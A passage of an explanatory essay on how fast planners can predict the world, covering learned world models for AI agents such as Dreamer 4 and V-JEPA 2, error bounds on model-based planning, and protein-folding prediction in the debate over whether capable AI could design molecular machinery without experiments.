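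The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people can predict events faster than they happen. The ball hung in the air until participants had made their predictions, and the maze did not change while they planned. In the first maze experiment, Ho and colleagues excluded any attempt that lasted more than 20 seconds. A plan for the next ten years has many more opportunities for error. If a planner had a 5 per cent chance of overlooking something important at each stage, a plan with 10 stages would have about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding such mistakes. With 100 stages, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. People can correct a plan as they go, but these experiments don't measure how much that helps over months or years.

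The experiments also don't show how much people rely on what they already know, because they used only unfamiliar scenes. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone planning a route through their home town, who can recall useful landmarks before simulating anything. They suggest that people combine such knowledge with just-in-time additions.

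## AI agents that plan inside learned world models

An AI agent can plan with a *world model*, which it learns from experience and uses to predict how its surroundings will change and respond to its actions. Because this model is a program, engineers can measure how fast it runs and how often its predictions fail.

A learned world model is usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers train it on recordings. The network predicts what comes next in a video, and the training program adjusts it to bring the prediction closer to what happened. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the network with another action, producing an imagined future, or *rollout*. The agent can use rollouts to practise in advance, or to compare plans when it has to act.

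### Practice inside an imagined game

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learned the video game Minecraft without playing it. Minecraft players gather materials and make tools in a world of blocks. Dreamer 4 had 2,541 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and learned from them in three stages:

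1. The world model learned to predict the video from earlier frames and actions.
2. It also learned to predict which actions the players would take and whether these would earn a reward for a given task, such as making a tool.
3. The agent played inside the model, starting from moments in the recordings. Training made its actions more likely when the predicted result was better than expected, and less likely when it was worse.

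The model generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, and the game runs at 20, so the speed ratio is 1.05. A basic version generated 0.8 frames per second because it took 64 passes to turn random noise into each frame. Cutting this to 4 passes raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but nearly tripled a standard measure of how unrealistic the video looks. Hafner and colleagues then trained the network to take bigger jumps between passes and streamlined its design. The final version is faster and much more realistic than the basic one.

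A speed ratio of 1.05 would give a forecast little lead time. This matters less here because the agent practises before the real game begins, so it has no deadline, and many processors can run separate rollouts at once.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. The best earlier agent trained only on recordings used about 100 times as much data and rarely got further than making sticks. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

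Dreamer 4 effectively looks about 333 steps, or 17 seconds, ahead. During practice, each step of delay makes a reward count for 0.3 per cent less, and the weights 1, 0.997, 0.997² and so on add up to about 333. A diamond 24,000 actions, or 20 minutes, away would count for practically nothing, so the designers give the agent a fixed sequence of smaller tasks that leads to the diamond.

The model's memory is even shorter, at 9.6 seconds. A human tester who played inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time.

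### Imagined worlds in real time

Other models generate many kinds of world. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates one that a user can walk around in from a written description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that it runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced its successor, also a real-time model, in *Genie 4* on 27 October. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That would give Genie 3 only about one minute, less than Parker-Holder and Fruchter report, perhaps because "consistent" has no fixed meaning. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* describes details that drift and objects that suddenly change or vanish.

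Nvidia's DreamDojo predicts what a robot will see as it moves. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that the model was trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people, then on a specific robot. A real-time version generates 10 frames per second and stays stable for over a minute.

Real-time simulation suits a human visitor but is slow for a planner. At that speed, an agent that compared 100 different ten-second futures one after another would need nearly 17 minutes. Much of the computation goes into generating images, which a robot may not need.

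### Planning without pictures

Meta's V-JEPA 2 turns each image into a set of numbers, called *features*, and predicts the features of later images instead of generating the images themselves. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the model was trained on more than a million hours of video, then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm.

The robot receives a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The planner tries 800 random actions in the model and measures how close each predicted result comes to the features of the photograph. It then draws 800 more actions, concentrated around the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes another picture and plans again.

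The planner takes 16 seconds to choose one action. An action lasts a quarter of a second in the training videos, so planning is 64 times slower than the movement itself. But in those 16 seconds the planner tries 8,000 actions in the model, which would take a real arm 2,000 seconds. The model is therefore about 125 times faster than the arm, but planning is still slower than acting because the planner tries thousands of actions for each one it chooses. The method works because the cup stays still while the robot waits.

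The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It moved a cup to the right place in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent, but it grasped the box in only 25 per cent of the trials that tested grasping alone. For the moving tasks, people also had to supply photographs of two intermediate stages.

*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes planning fast enough for a world that keeps changing while the agent plans. Its planner first constructs one promising sequence of 25 actions, in five blocks of five. It then tries variations and predicts the final result of each one directly, without computing the states in between, much as Pangu-Weather jumps 24 hours at a time. Fast-JEPA needs 133 predictions, while a planner that went through all five blocks for each variation would need 645. In a direct comparison, step-by-step predictions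 took about twice as long overall and gave no better results.

Fast-JEPA takes about 13 milliseconds to plan 1 to 2.5 seconds of movement, a speed ratio of roughly 75 to 185. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four simulated control tasks, first ignoring planning time and then in versions where a target or a doorway moved during planning. The table also shows LeWM, the planner from *LeWorldModel* (2026), and two versions of a system called INTACT.

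| Planner | Success, planning time ignored | Success, moving world | Planning time, moving world |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 82% | 2% | 768 ms |
| INTACT with extra search | 96% | 35% | 115 ms |
| INTACT | 96% | 56% | 25 ms |
| Fast-JEPA | 96.5% | 74% | 13 ms |

LeWM is still faster than the world, with a speed ratio between 1.3 and 3.2, but by the time its plan is ready, between a third and three-quarters of the period the plan covers has passed. The comparison between LeWM and Fast-JEPA exaggerates the effect of delay, because the moving tasks are harder even without delay and the planners differ in more than speed. The two INTACT rows are better evidence because both versions use the same trained network. The extra search slightly improved the average when planning time didn't count, but lowered it by 21 percentage points when it did.

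### The price of a slightly wrong model

A fast rollout is still only as accurate as the model, and its errors build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. In 2002 Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by planning with a slightly wrong model. A simplified version of the bound has a short proof.

Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 1 point per step. At every step, the model's probability for any outcome or group of outcomes is within ε of the true one. If the imagined future and the real one run side by side, they can then be matched so that they part with a probability of at most ε at each step. After t steps, the probability that they have parted is at most tε, and each step after they part can make the predicted score wrong by up to one point. Over H steps, the predicted score of any plan is therefore wrong by at most

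ε(1 + 2 + ... + H) = εH(H + 1)/2

The agent picks the plan with the best predicted score. It may overrate that plan by this amount and underrate the truly best plan by just as much, so

loss ≤ εH(H + 1)

With a 1 per cent error, an agent that plans 10 steps loses at most 1.1 of 10 possible points. Over 100 steps the bound is 101 points, which guarantees nothing, since only 100 points are available.

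An agent can therefore do better with a shorter *planning horizon*, the number of steps it looks ahead. If a task lasts 100 steps and the agent plans only the first H, it may miss up to 100 − H points later on. In exchange, it avoids the part of the model's error that grows fastest. For ε = 0.01 the worst cases are:

| Steps planned | Loss from model error | Loss from ignoring later steps | Total |
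|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 90 | 91.1 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 75 | 81.5 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 50 | 75.5 |
| 75 | 57 | 25 | 82 |
| 100 | 101 | 0 | 101 |

Planning about half the task gives the best guarantee. If the model's error were ten times smaller, the agent should plan all 100 steps, for a maximum loss of 10.1 points. So a more accurate model justifies a longer horizon. *RoboJEPA* (2026) presents scaling laws that describe how the performance of models of real robots changes with the amount of computing used in training.

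Agents can reduce the loss by observing the world again after a few steps, as V-JEPA 2 does after every action. Each observation replaces the imagined state with a real one. But planning far ahead remains difficult. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) raised success from 29 to 90 per cent on tasks that require contact with objects, and from 11 to 46 per cent for goals 100 steps away.

The bound is a worst case, and many errors are harmless. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes language models that learned to predict the results of actions in text-based environments. In simulated household tasks, they predicted over 99 per cent of next states correctly. At an error rate of 1 per cent, only about 60 per cent of 50-step rollouts would be free of mistakes. Yet in environments with clear rules, plans made in the model succeeded in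 the real environment more than 90 per cent as often as plans made there directly. In a simulated online shop, the figure was about 70 per cent, but it rose to nearly 100 per cent when the rollouts started from real observations.

Searching for the best plan can also make errors worse. If 100 plans are all worth 10 points and a model's estimates are off by up to 3 points in either direction, the planner will choose an overrated plan, with an estimate of nearly 13, because it picks the highest estimate. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this problem model exploitation. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that although Fast-JEPA's search can never make the predicted result worse, it may make the real one worse.

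Agents that train inside a learned world model face a similar problem. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that are rare in the model's training recordings, where the model is least reliable. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that addresses this by collecting new experience with the improved agent and using it to update the model.

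### Keeping only what matters for reward

Designers can let a model be wrong about anything that doesn't affect the agent's choices. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with such a model. The model predicted only the reward, the likely final outcome and which moves were worth considering, and didn't have to reproduce the board or the screen.

Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a precise form in the same year and called it *value equivalence*. A *value function* v gives each state a number for how much reward an agent can expect from there. For a given action, a model is equivalent to the world with respect to v if both give the same result for

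expected reward now + γ × expected v of the next state

where γ is a weight that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot pushes a ball down a slope. The ball rolls through the left exit with probability 0.3, through the right exit with probability 0.5, and into a pit with probability 0.2. Both exits are worth 10 points and the pit is worth nothing, so the expected value is 8. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to the left exit and 0.2 to the pit gives the correct expected value for this task, even though it rules out the right exit, which the ball takes half the time.

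If only the right exit earns points, the true expected value is 5, but the model predicts 0. The model merged two outcomes that the original task didn't require it to separate, much as the people in the maze experiments ignored obstacles that didn't affect their route. Each additional task rules out some wrong models. A model that gives the correct value both when only the left exit earns points and when only the right one does must have all three probabilities right.

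Later systems differ in how much they tie their models to reward. TD-MPC (2022) combines a learned model with estimates of future reward. V-JEPA 2 learned its features from video without any reward, so it can work towards different goals as long as a photograph can show them.

### How much a capable agent has to model

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if it was trained only to choose an action in each situation. Anyone who can give such an agent different goals and watch what it does can work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

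Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always responds the same way to the same history and goal. Its goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, where n is the *depth*, or choices between such sequences. The agent must also be competent, meaning that if the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this agent must achieve it with probability at least q(1 − δ), where δ is the maximum failure rate.

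The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. Suppose a robot can try a sticky door ten times, and can aim either to open it more than r times or to open it at most r times. Its first action shows which goal it is pursuing. If a perfectly competent robot chooses "more than 6" when r is 6 but "at most 7" when r is 7, the door probably opens about seven times in ten. An observer can infer this rate from the robot's choices, even though the robot may never have calculated it.

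Longer sequences give a more precise answer. For a large n and a small δ, the error in the extracted probabilities is at most proportional to

δ/√n + 1/n

Making the goals four times deeper halves the first term and quarters the second. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it meets the competence condition for deep enough goals. The model can still be badly wrong about very rare events, because they hardly affect the agent's success.

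Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent cares only about the next step, its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities of different outcomes. To choose between two buttons that might open a door, such an agent only needs to know which works more often, not how often each works. In experiments, the researchers recovered accurate models from agents that were competent on average but failed completely at some goals.

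The theorem concerns information, and doesn't show that an agent runs its model or could run it quickly. A competent agent's knowledge might be spread across many learned reactions, and an observer might have to ask many questions to extract it.

By contrast, value equivalence allows a model to leave out most of the world. The two ideas are compatible because how much a model can leave out depends on how many goals the agent has. MuZero needs to predict only what affects the score of the game it is playing, but an agent that has to pursue any goal in its environment can leave out very little.

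In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how to simplify a world model used to test AI agents before release. The simplified model has to work for any agent, so its designers can't leave out details just because one agent doesn't need them. They find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, and conclude that no single model is best in every respect. One procedure minimises memory, another identifies the limits of what an agent can learn, and another helps people trace the causes of a bad outcome.

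For example, a model can correctly simulate a keypad that locks after three wrong codes by storing only the number of wrong attempts. An investigator who wants to know why the keypad locked needs a record of which codes the agent entered and when. Storing that record takes more memory but doesn't make the model any more accurate about what the keypad will do next.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* disputes that an agent could ever finish learning its world. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is always bigger than the agent. Earlier work built this in by limiting the agent's capacity, but here the limit comes from the agent being part of its environment. The paper proves that such an agent, whatever its capacity, is equivalent to one that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states.

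Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent sees completely, so it doesn't apply to an embedded agent. Such an agent has to keep revising its model, whereas theirs could learn one accurate model and keep it. *The World Is Bigger!* proposes measuring how well an embedded agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. In the paper's experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting. Simpler networks, whose layers are all linear, did better and improved as they got larger.

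The conflict is smaller for an agent with a limited job. A kitchen robot's designers might describe the kitchen by the positions of a few dozen objects, rounded so that the number of states is finite. Richens and colleagues' result would then apply to this coarse description if it determines the probabilities of what happens next. This is a probabilistic version of the condition Israeli and Goldenfeld imposed on their blocks of cells, and a real kitchen would satisfy it only approximately. Someone might move the furniture, and the robot would have to learn again.

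### Starting the next step early

A fast model can also save time without replacing a slower, more reliable one. AI agents that use language models often spend minutes or hours on a task because each step must wait for the previous step's result. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues use a fast model to predict that result so that work on the next step can begin at once. Computer processors have long used the same technique when executing instructions.

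In their chess experiment, two players used the language model GPT-5 with a setting for long reasoning. While one player thought about a move:

1. A fast version of GPT-5, with less reasoning, guessed up to three moves that the player might make.
2. The opponent started to work out a reply to each guess.
3. When the player finally moved, the program compared the move with the guesses.
4. If one was right, the opponent continued with the reply already under way. If none was, the program discarded all the replies and the opponent started again.

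With one guess, the fast model was right 31 per cent of the time and the game took 12 per cent less time. With three guesses, it was right 55 per cent of the time and the game took 19.5 per cent less time. A wrong guess never affected the game, because the slow model still chose every move.

Ye and colleagues also calculated how much time the method can save. If a guess is right with probability p and making it takes no time, a long task gets shorter by a fraction of

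p/(1 + p)

The predicted saving is 35 per cent for p = 0.55. The measured saving was smaller, partly because guessing takes time and partly because some correct guesses led to positions where the reply was easy anyway. Even perfect guesses would cut the time by at most half, since the program looks only one step ahead and so can overlap only two steps. Guessing several steps ahead could save more.

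Preparing replies early saves time but takes extra computing, most of which is wasted when the program prepares three replies and uses at most one. The method also requires that the program can undo whatever it starts too early. A chess program can throw away a reply to a move that nobody made. An online shop's agent can safely check whether a customer may return an item before the customer asks, but it should wait for the request before it places an order or deletes a record.

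## Protein folding and the dispute over planning without experiments

Before an AI agent takes a step it cannot undo, it needs some way to check what will happen. It can run an experiment, which takes time and materials, or rely on a model. People have long disputed how far models can replace experiments for very capable AI, and both sides have used protein folding as an example.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and most proteins work only after the chain folds into a particular shape. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) describes the biochemist Christian Anfinsen's proposal that, under suitable conditions, the sequence of amino acids contains all the information the chain needs to reach that shape. If each of 100 links in a chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or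 about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Yet many proteins fold in microseconds to seconds. According to one leading theory, the forces between the atoms guide the chain towards its final shape, as a rough funnel guides a marble.

### A billion times slower than the molecule

The most direct way to predict folding is *molecular dynamics*. A computer calculates the forces on every atom in the protein and the surrounding water, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Atoms vibrate so fast that one step can cover only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. According to *Streaming Molecular Dynamics Simulation Data for On-the-fly Processing and Analysis* (2026), processes such as folding therefore take billions to trillions of steps. The computer can split the atoms among many processors, but it still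 has to run the steps one after another.

Shaw, Adams and colleagues (2021) describe Anton 3, a supercomputer designed specially for these simulations. With 512 nodes, it simulates a million atoms at just over 100 microseconds per day, so

speed ratio = 0.0001 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 billionths

Anton 3 simulates about 100 microseconds of a protein's motion a day, so a protein that folds in a millisecond takes ten days to simulate, and one that folds in a second takes 27 years. It ran these simulations more than 100 times faster than any other computer available in 2021. Those computers would have needed about three years to simulate the same millisecond. The chip company Cerebras has since reported 1.1 million steps per second on a single very large chip, 20 per cent more than Anton 3. With steps of one femtosecond, the simulation still runs at about a billionth of the speed of the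 real protein.

Many computers can also run short simulations side by side, and statistical methods can combine the results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the volunteer network Folding@home produced more than 100 milliseconds of simulated motion in this way. But Griffié and colleagues write that researchers can still directly observe complete folding only in small, fast-folding proteins.

### The final shape without the path

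AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds. Its second version far outperformed earlier methods in 2020. Griffié and colleagues explain that AlphaFold and similar systems learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that laboratories have worked out over decades, and from the sequences of related proteins across many species.

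These sequences contain clues about which parts of the chain touch. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes the 20th larger, the protein may stop working unless the 75th becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many species, which suggests that they touch even though they are far apart along the chain. With enough of these clues and enough known structures to learn from, a neural network can estimate where each part of the protein ends up.

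AlphaFold is a learned, approximate shortcut. Computational irreducibility doesn't rule it out, because irreducibility concerns a system's exact later state, and AlphaFold leaves out the water around the protein and all the motion.

A protein may still fold faster than a model can predict its shape. If the prediction takes ten minutes and the protein folds in a millisecond, the prediction runs at less than two millionths of the protein's speed. For a planner, however, the comparison that matters is with laboratory work, because learning the shape by experiment means making the protein, preparing a sample and measuring it. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) notes that two of the main methods are expensive and need lengthy preparation and analysis. If this work takes three months, a ten-minute prediction is about 13,000 times faster.

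The prediction also depends on decades of laboratory work. Griffié and colleagues credit AlphaFold's success as much to that work and the sharing of its results as to better algorithms. Like the training of a weather model, this work is finished before anyone needs a particular prediction.

### What the final shape leaves out

A predicted structure doesn't show the order in which the parts fold, how long this takes, or how often the chain misfolds. In a living cell, a protein often starts folding while the cell is still building it, and other molecules help it fold. Some proteins never settle into one shape. AlphaFold's low confidence about part of a protein often reflects a real lack of fixed shape there.

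Rates are especially hard to predict. To change shape, a molecule usually has to get over an energy barrier, and the rate at which it does so is roughly proportional to

e^(−B/kT)

where B is the height of the barrier and kT, a measure of the available heat energy, is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in B changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 3 changes it about 150-fold. A model can therefore be nearly right about the energies and still be badly wrong about the timing.

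Newer models are designed to recover some of the motion. Microsoft's BioEmu generates many shapes of the same protein, in roughly the proportions that occur. BioEmu's training data included structures predicted by AlphaFold, more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, and laboratory measurements of protein stability, according to *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025). *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) calls BioEmu a substantial advance but warns that a wrong starting structure can spoil the whole set of predicted shapes.

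BioEmu2, released in November 2026, also handles groups of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. For proteins, it finds about half of the states that an equally large sample from molecular dynamics would contain. Its average energy error for the states it finds is 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole. With an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, it would predict a split of about 84 to 16 between two states that are equally common.

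BioEmu2 can also jump forward in time, generating a possible later shape from the current shape and a time interval without computing the motion in between. Gastegger and colleagues used jumps of up to 5 microseconds, billions of times longer than an ordinary simulation step, to study a protein fragment called PUMA, which folds as it attaches to another protein. Their 500 runs covered more than 3 seconds of simulated time. A simulation that computed every step, at 100 microseconds per day, would need more than 80 years to cover the same time. PUMA attached correctly in 78 per cent of the runs, and about three-quarters of these first passed through a state with a misplaced helix. In one run, the helix stayed out of place for over half a millisecond and then moved into position within a single jump of 1 microsecond, so the model gives no detail of that movement.

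Over shorter times, the jumps look fairly reliable. In tests on 78 molecular systems, most of BioEmu2's results after 100 nanoseconds differed from molecular dynamics no more than two halves of the simulation data differed from each other. Where the difference was larger, BioEmu2 usually predicted motion that was too fast. A hundred short jumps were about as accurate as one long one, so there was no clear sign of the accumulating errors that limit many world models. But Gastegger and colleagues say they have not established that the model predicts slower folding and binding accurately. The PUMA result is therefore a hypothesis for laboratories to test.

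### The case for trial and error

In a 2022 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that a very capable AI could design new molecular machinery that worked without a long series of trials, and he cited AlphaFold as a reason to take the idea seriously. Sokolsky (2022) replied in *Contra EY* that Yudkowsky had left out the slow steps, since even a brilliant inventor has to find out how new things behave, and laboratory and factory work takes time.

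Sokolsky's main evidence is historical. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years later. mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the first laboratory synthesis to mass production. He estimates from such cases that an AI would need at least 30 years to develop something equally new. He also argues that predicting single structures, as AlphaFold does, is far from designing complicated molecular systems without experiments.

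The history is weak evidence for any particular number of years. Commenters on the post pointed out that such intervals include periods when few people were working on the problem, and that about 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, long before the date Sokolsky gives for mass production. Some of his technical examples are also out of date. He noted that AlphaFold could not predict the structures of groups of proteins or include small molecules, but newer models do both.

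Sokolsky also relies on a commenter called anonymousaisafety, who argues that an AI could replace experiments entirely only if it could simulate physical systems both accurately and efficiently. But many problems have no known efficient method that always finds the best answer, and simulations of continuous processes usually need shorter steps, and so more time, to be more accurate. The commenter gives the example of an Nvidia tool that cut a three-hour circuit calculation to three seconds, with 94 per cent accuracy. Engineers can use it for everyday work, but they should still run the slow calculation before ordering a product that takes weeks or months to manufacture.

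This is a good argument against perfect simulation, but a much less persuasive one that a planner needs it. Molecular dynamics runs a billion times slower than a real protein folds, yet AlphaFold still usefully predicts the final shape.

Another forum post, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, makes a stronger case for experiments. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, because other people have already studied each chip on it thoroughly. Nobody has studied the parts for new kinds of molecular machines that thoroughly. The basic laws of physics are known, but calculating the behaviour of a large system from them is impractical, so scientists use simplified models and check them by experiment. On this view, designers lack data about the parts, and they can't get it by thinking faster alone.

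### Thinking in place of testing

In a comment replying to that post, Yudkowsky recalled that people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might be unable to predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for specially chosen proteins that fold in predictable ways. AlphaFold, which was far from a superintelligence, later succeeded with natural proteins, which he had considered the harder case. In his view, the reasoning in the post would have ruled out AlphaFold too.

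AlphaFold's success is a good reason to doubt that something is unpredictable just because nobody can simulate it, but it doesn't show that every problem has a similar shortcut. Another commenter replied that AlphaFold still makes many errors, especially in long loops of the protein chain, and that the doubters of 2008 may have had a broader problem in mind, such as how proteins interact.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that fast thinking alone doesn't speed up everything. If a shopping trip takes two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop, a car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes. The whole trip still takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast as before.

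But they argue that a good thinker can also reduce the time spent on experiments. It may realise that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many simple tests at once and interpret the results together. Their main example is Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers waited years for an eclipse to test it on new data, but the theory already explained the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory did not fully explain. A careful thinker could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse.

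AlphaFold also drew its answers from existing data. But general relativity is a compact theory with precise consequences, and the measurements of Mercury's orbit happened to be available. Comparable data don't exist for many questions about how proteins move.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each of which takes two weeks and depends on the one before. The laboratory work takes 40 weeks, however fast the planner thinks between rounds. If better predictions reduce the number of rounds to five, the work takes ten weeks. Sokolsky's 30 years would correspond to about 780 such rounds, one after another. How many rounds a new technology needs, how long each takes and how many can run in parallel are empirical questions that can't be worked out from general arguments about intelligence or computation.

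### Are natural proteins unusually easy?

Yudkowsky has also argued that AlphaFold's success was foreseeable, because evolution kept finding proteins that fold reliably, which suggests that folding follows regular patterns a machine could learn. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* objects that these patterns hold only for the proteins evolution kept, which belong to a few thousand families of shapes, a tiny part of what is chemically possible. In standard simplified models, the general folding problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. On this view, AlphaFold has learned the patterns of one unusually well-organised group of proteins.

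The objection is sound, but the conclusion that such a system is "guaranteed to fail" outside this group is too strong. NP-hardness, like the lattice-gas result, is weak evidence of how hard a typical case is. Griffié and colleagues report that the new methods have also improved success rates in protein design.

A designer can also avoid the hard cases by choosing molecules that are easy to predict, which is what Yudkowsky meant by specially chosen proteins. An astronomer, by contrast, has to predict the planets that exist. Choosing predictable molecules works only if some of them can also do the job, which is an empirical question whose answer may differ from job to job.

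### Plans that need less prediction

Engineers already make their surroundings more predictable by building with standard parts. A commenter on *Making Nanobots* points out that chip designers need detailed physics to develop a transistor, but can then treat it as a simple component when they design a circuit. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for a way to group cells that gave a simple rule, whereas engineers can build parts that a simple rule describes. However, someone first has to establish that the parts behave as intended, which usually takes experiments.

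A planner can also leave a safety margin. One of Sokolsky's critics imagines a chemical bond whose strength is uncertain by 5 per cent. A designer who needs to break it can apply 10 per cent more energy than the estimate. This works because a little too much energy does no harm in the example. A margin would work less well for a protein that has to attach to one molecule but not to a similar one, since making it stickier could make it attach to both. Rates are difficult too, because a small error in the energy can make the predicted rate wrong by a large factor.

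If each of ten steps in a plan works with probability 0.94, the whole plan succeeds only 54 per cent of the time. If each step has an independent and equally reliable backup, the chance that both fail is 0.06², or 0.36 per cent, and the plan succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest that a planner unsure how the world works can take its ten best guesses and build a device that works under any of them. They cite the GPS satellites, whose designers included one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not.

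The calculation depends heavily on the two versions of a step failing independently. If both rely on the same wrong prediction, they are likely to fail together. BioEmu's predicted shapes can share an error in this way when they start from a wrong structure, however many the model generates. Ten guesses also provide no protection if none of them is correct.

Feedback can make long predictions unnecessary. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off. Another of Sokolsky's critics recommends the same approach for chaotic systems and advises against relying on their long-term behaviour unless you can make small adjustments along the way. The planner then has to predict only as far as the next measurement.

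Feedback is a kind of trial and error that happens during a plan instead of before it. It works well when measurements are quick and mistakes are small enough to correct. If each measurement takes a laboratory two weeks, a plan that needs constant correction will also be slow. Feedback is therefore a strong reply to the claim that planners must predict everything in advance, but a much weaker reply to the claim that they must wait for results from the physical world.

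### Where research still waits for the laboratory

Research from 2026 on protein motion gives both sides some support. Griffié and colleagues argue that a shortage of good data limits models of how proteins fold and move. Folding paths have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, and more simulation doesn't automatically fill the gap. Most of Folding@home's 100 milliseconds of simulation proved unusable for training general models, because the conditions varied and the data covered too few kinds of proteins and shapes.

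BioEmu2 is more versatile than BioEmu, but BioEmu still predicts the behaviour of single proteins better. Gastegger and colleagues think this is probably because BioEmu was trained partly on laboratory measurements of stability, which they have not yet used for BioEmu2.

A small amount of laboratory information can also greatly improve a prediction. BioEmu2 at first placed the parts of a complex of several proteins with 4,020 amino acids about 71 ångströms from their true positions on average. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) When the researchers specified a single point of contact between two of the chains, the error fell to 5 ångströms. An experiment that established one contact could replace a much longer effort to measure the whole structure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of reduction in laboratory work, although the model still needed to be given the contact.

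Laboratories are also getting faster. Griffié and colleagues describe instruments that pull on single protein molecules and record how they unfold and refold. Newer versions can follow many molecules at once and run with less human help, which shortens each round of experiments.

Some experiments are slow because the process they study is slow. In Alzheimer's disease, abnormal proteins can start to build up in the brain 20 years before the first symptoms. A model that ran faster than the disease would be extremely useful, but the build-up is too large and too slow for most molecular simulations. Measuring the proteins would be quicker than waiting for symptoms, but it is an unreliable forecast, because many people with detectable abnormal proteins remain cognitively stable for long periods.
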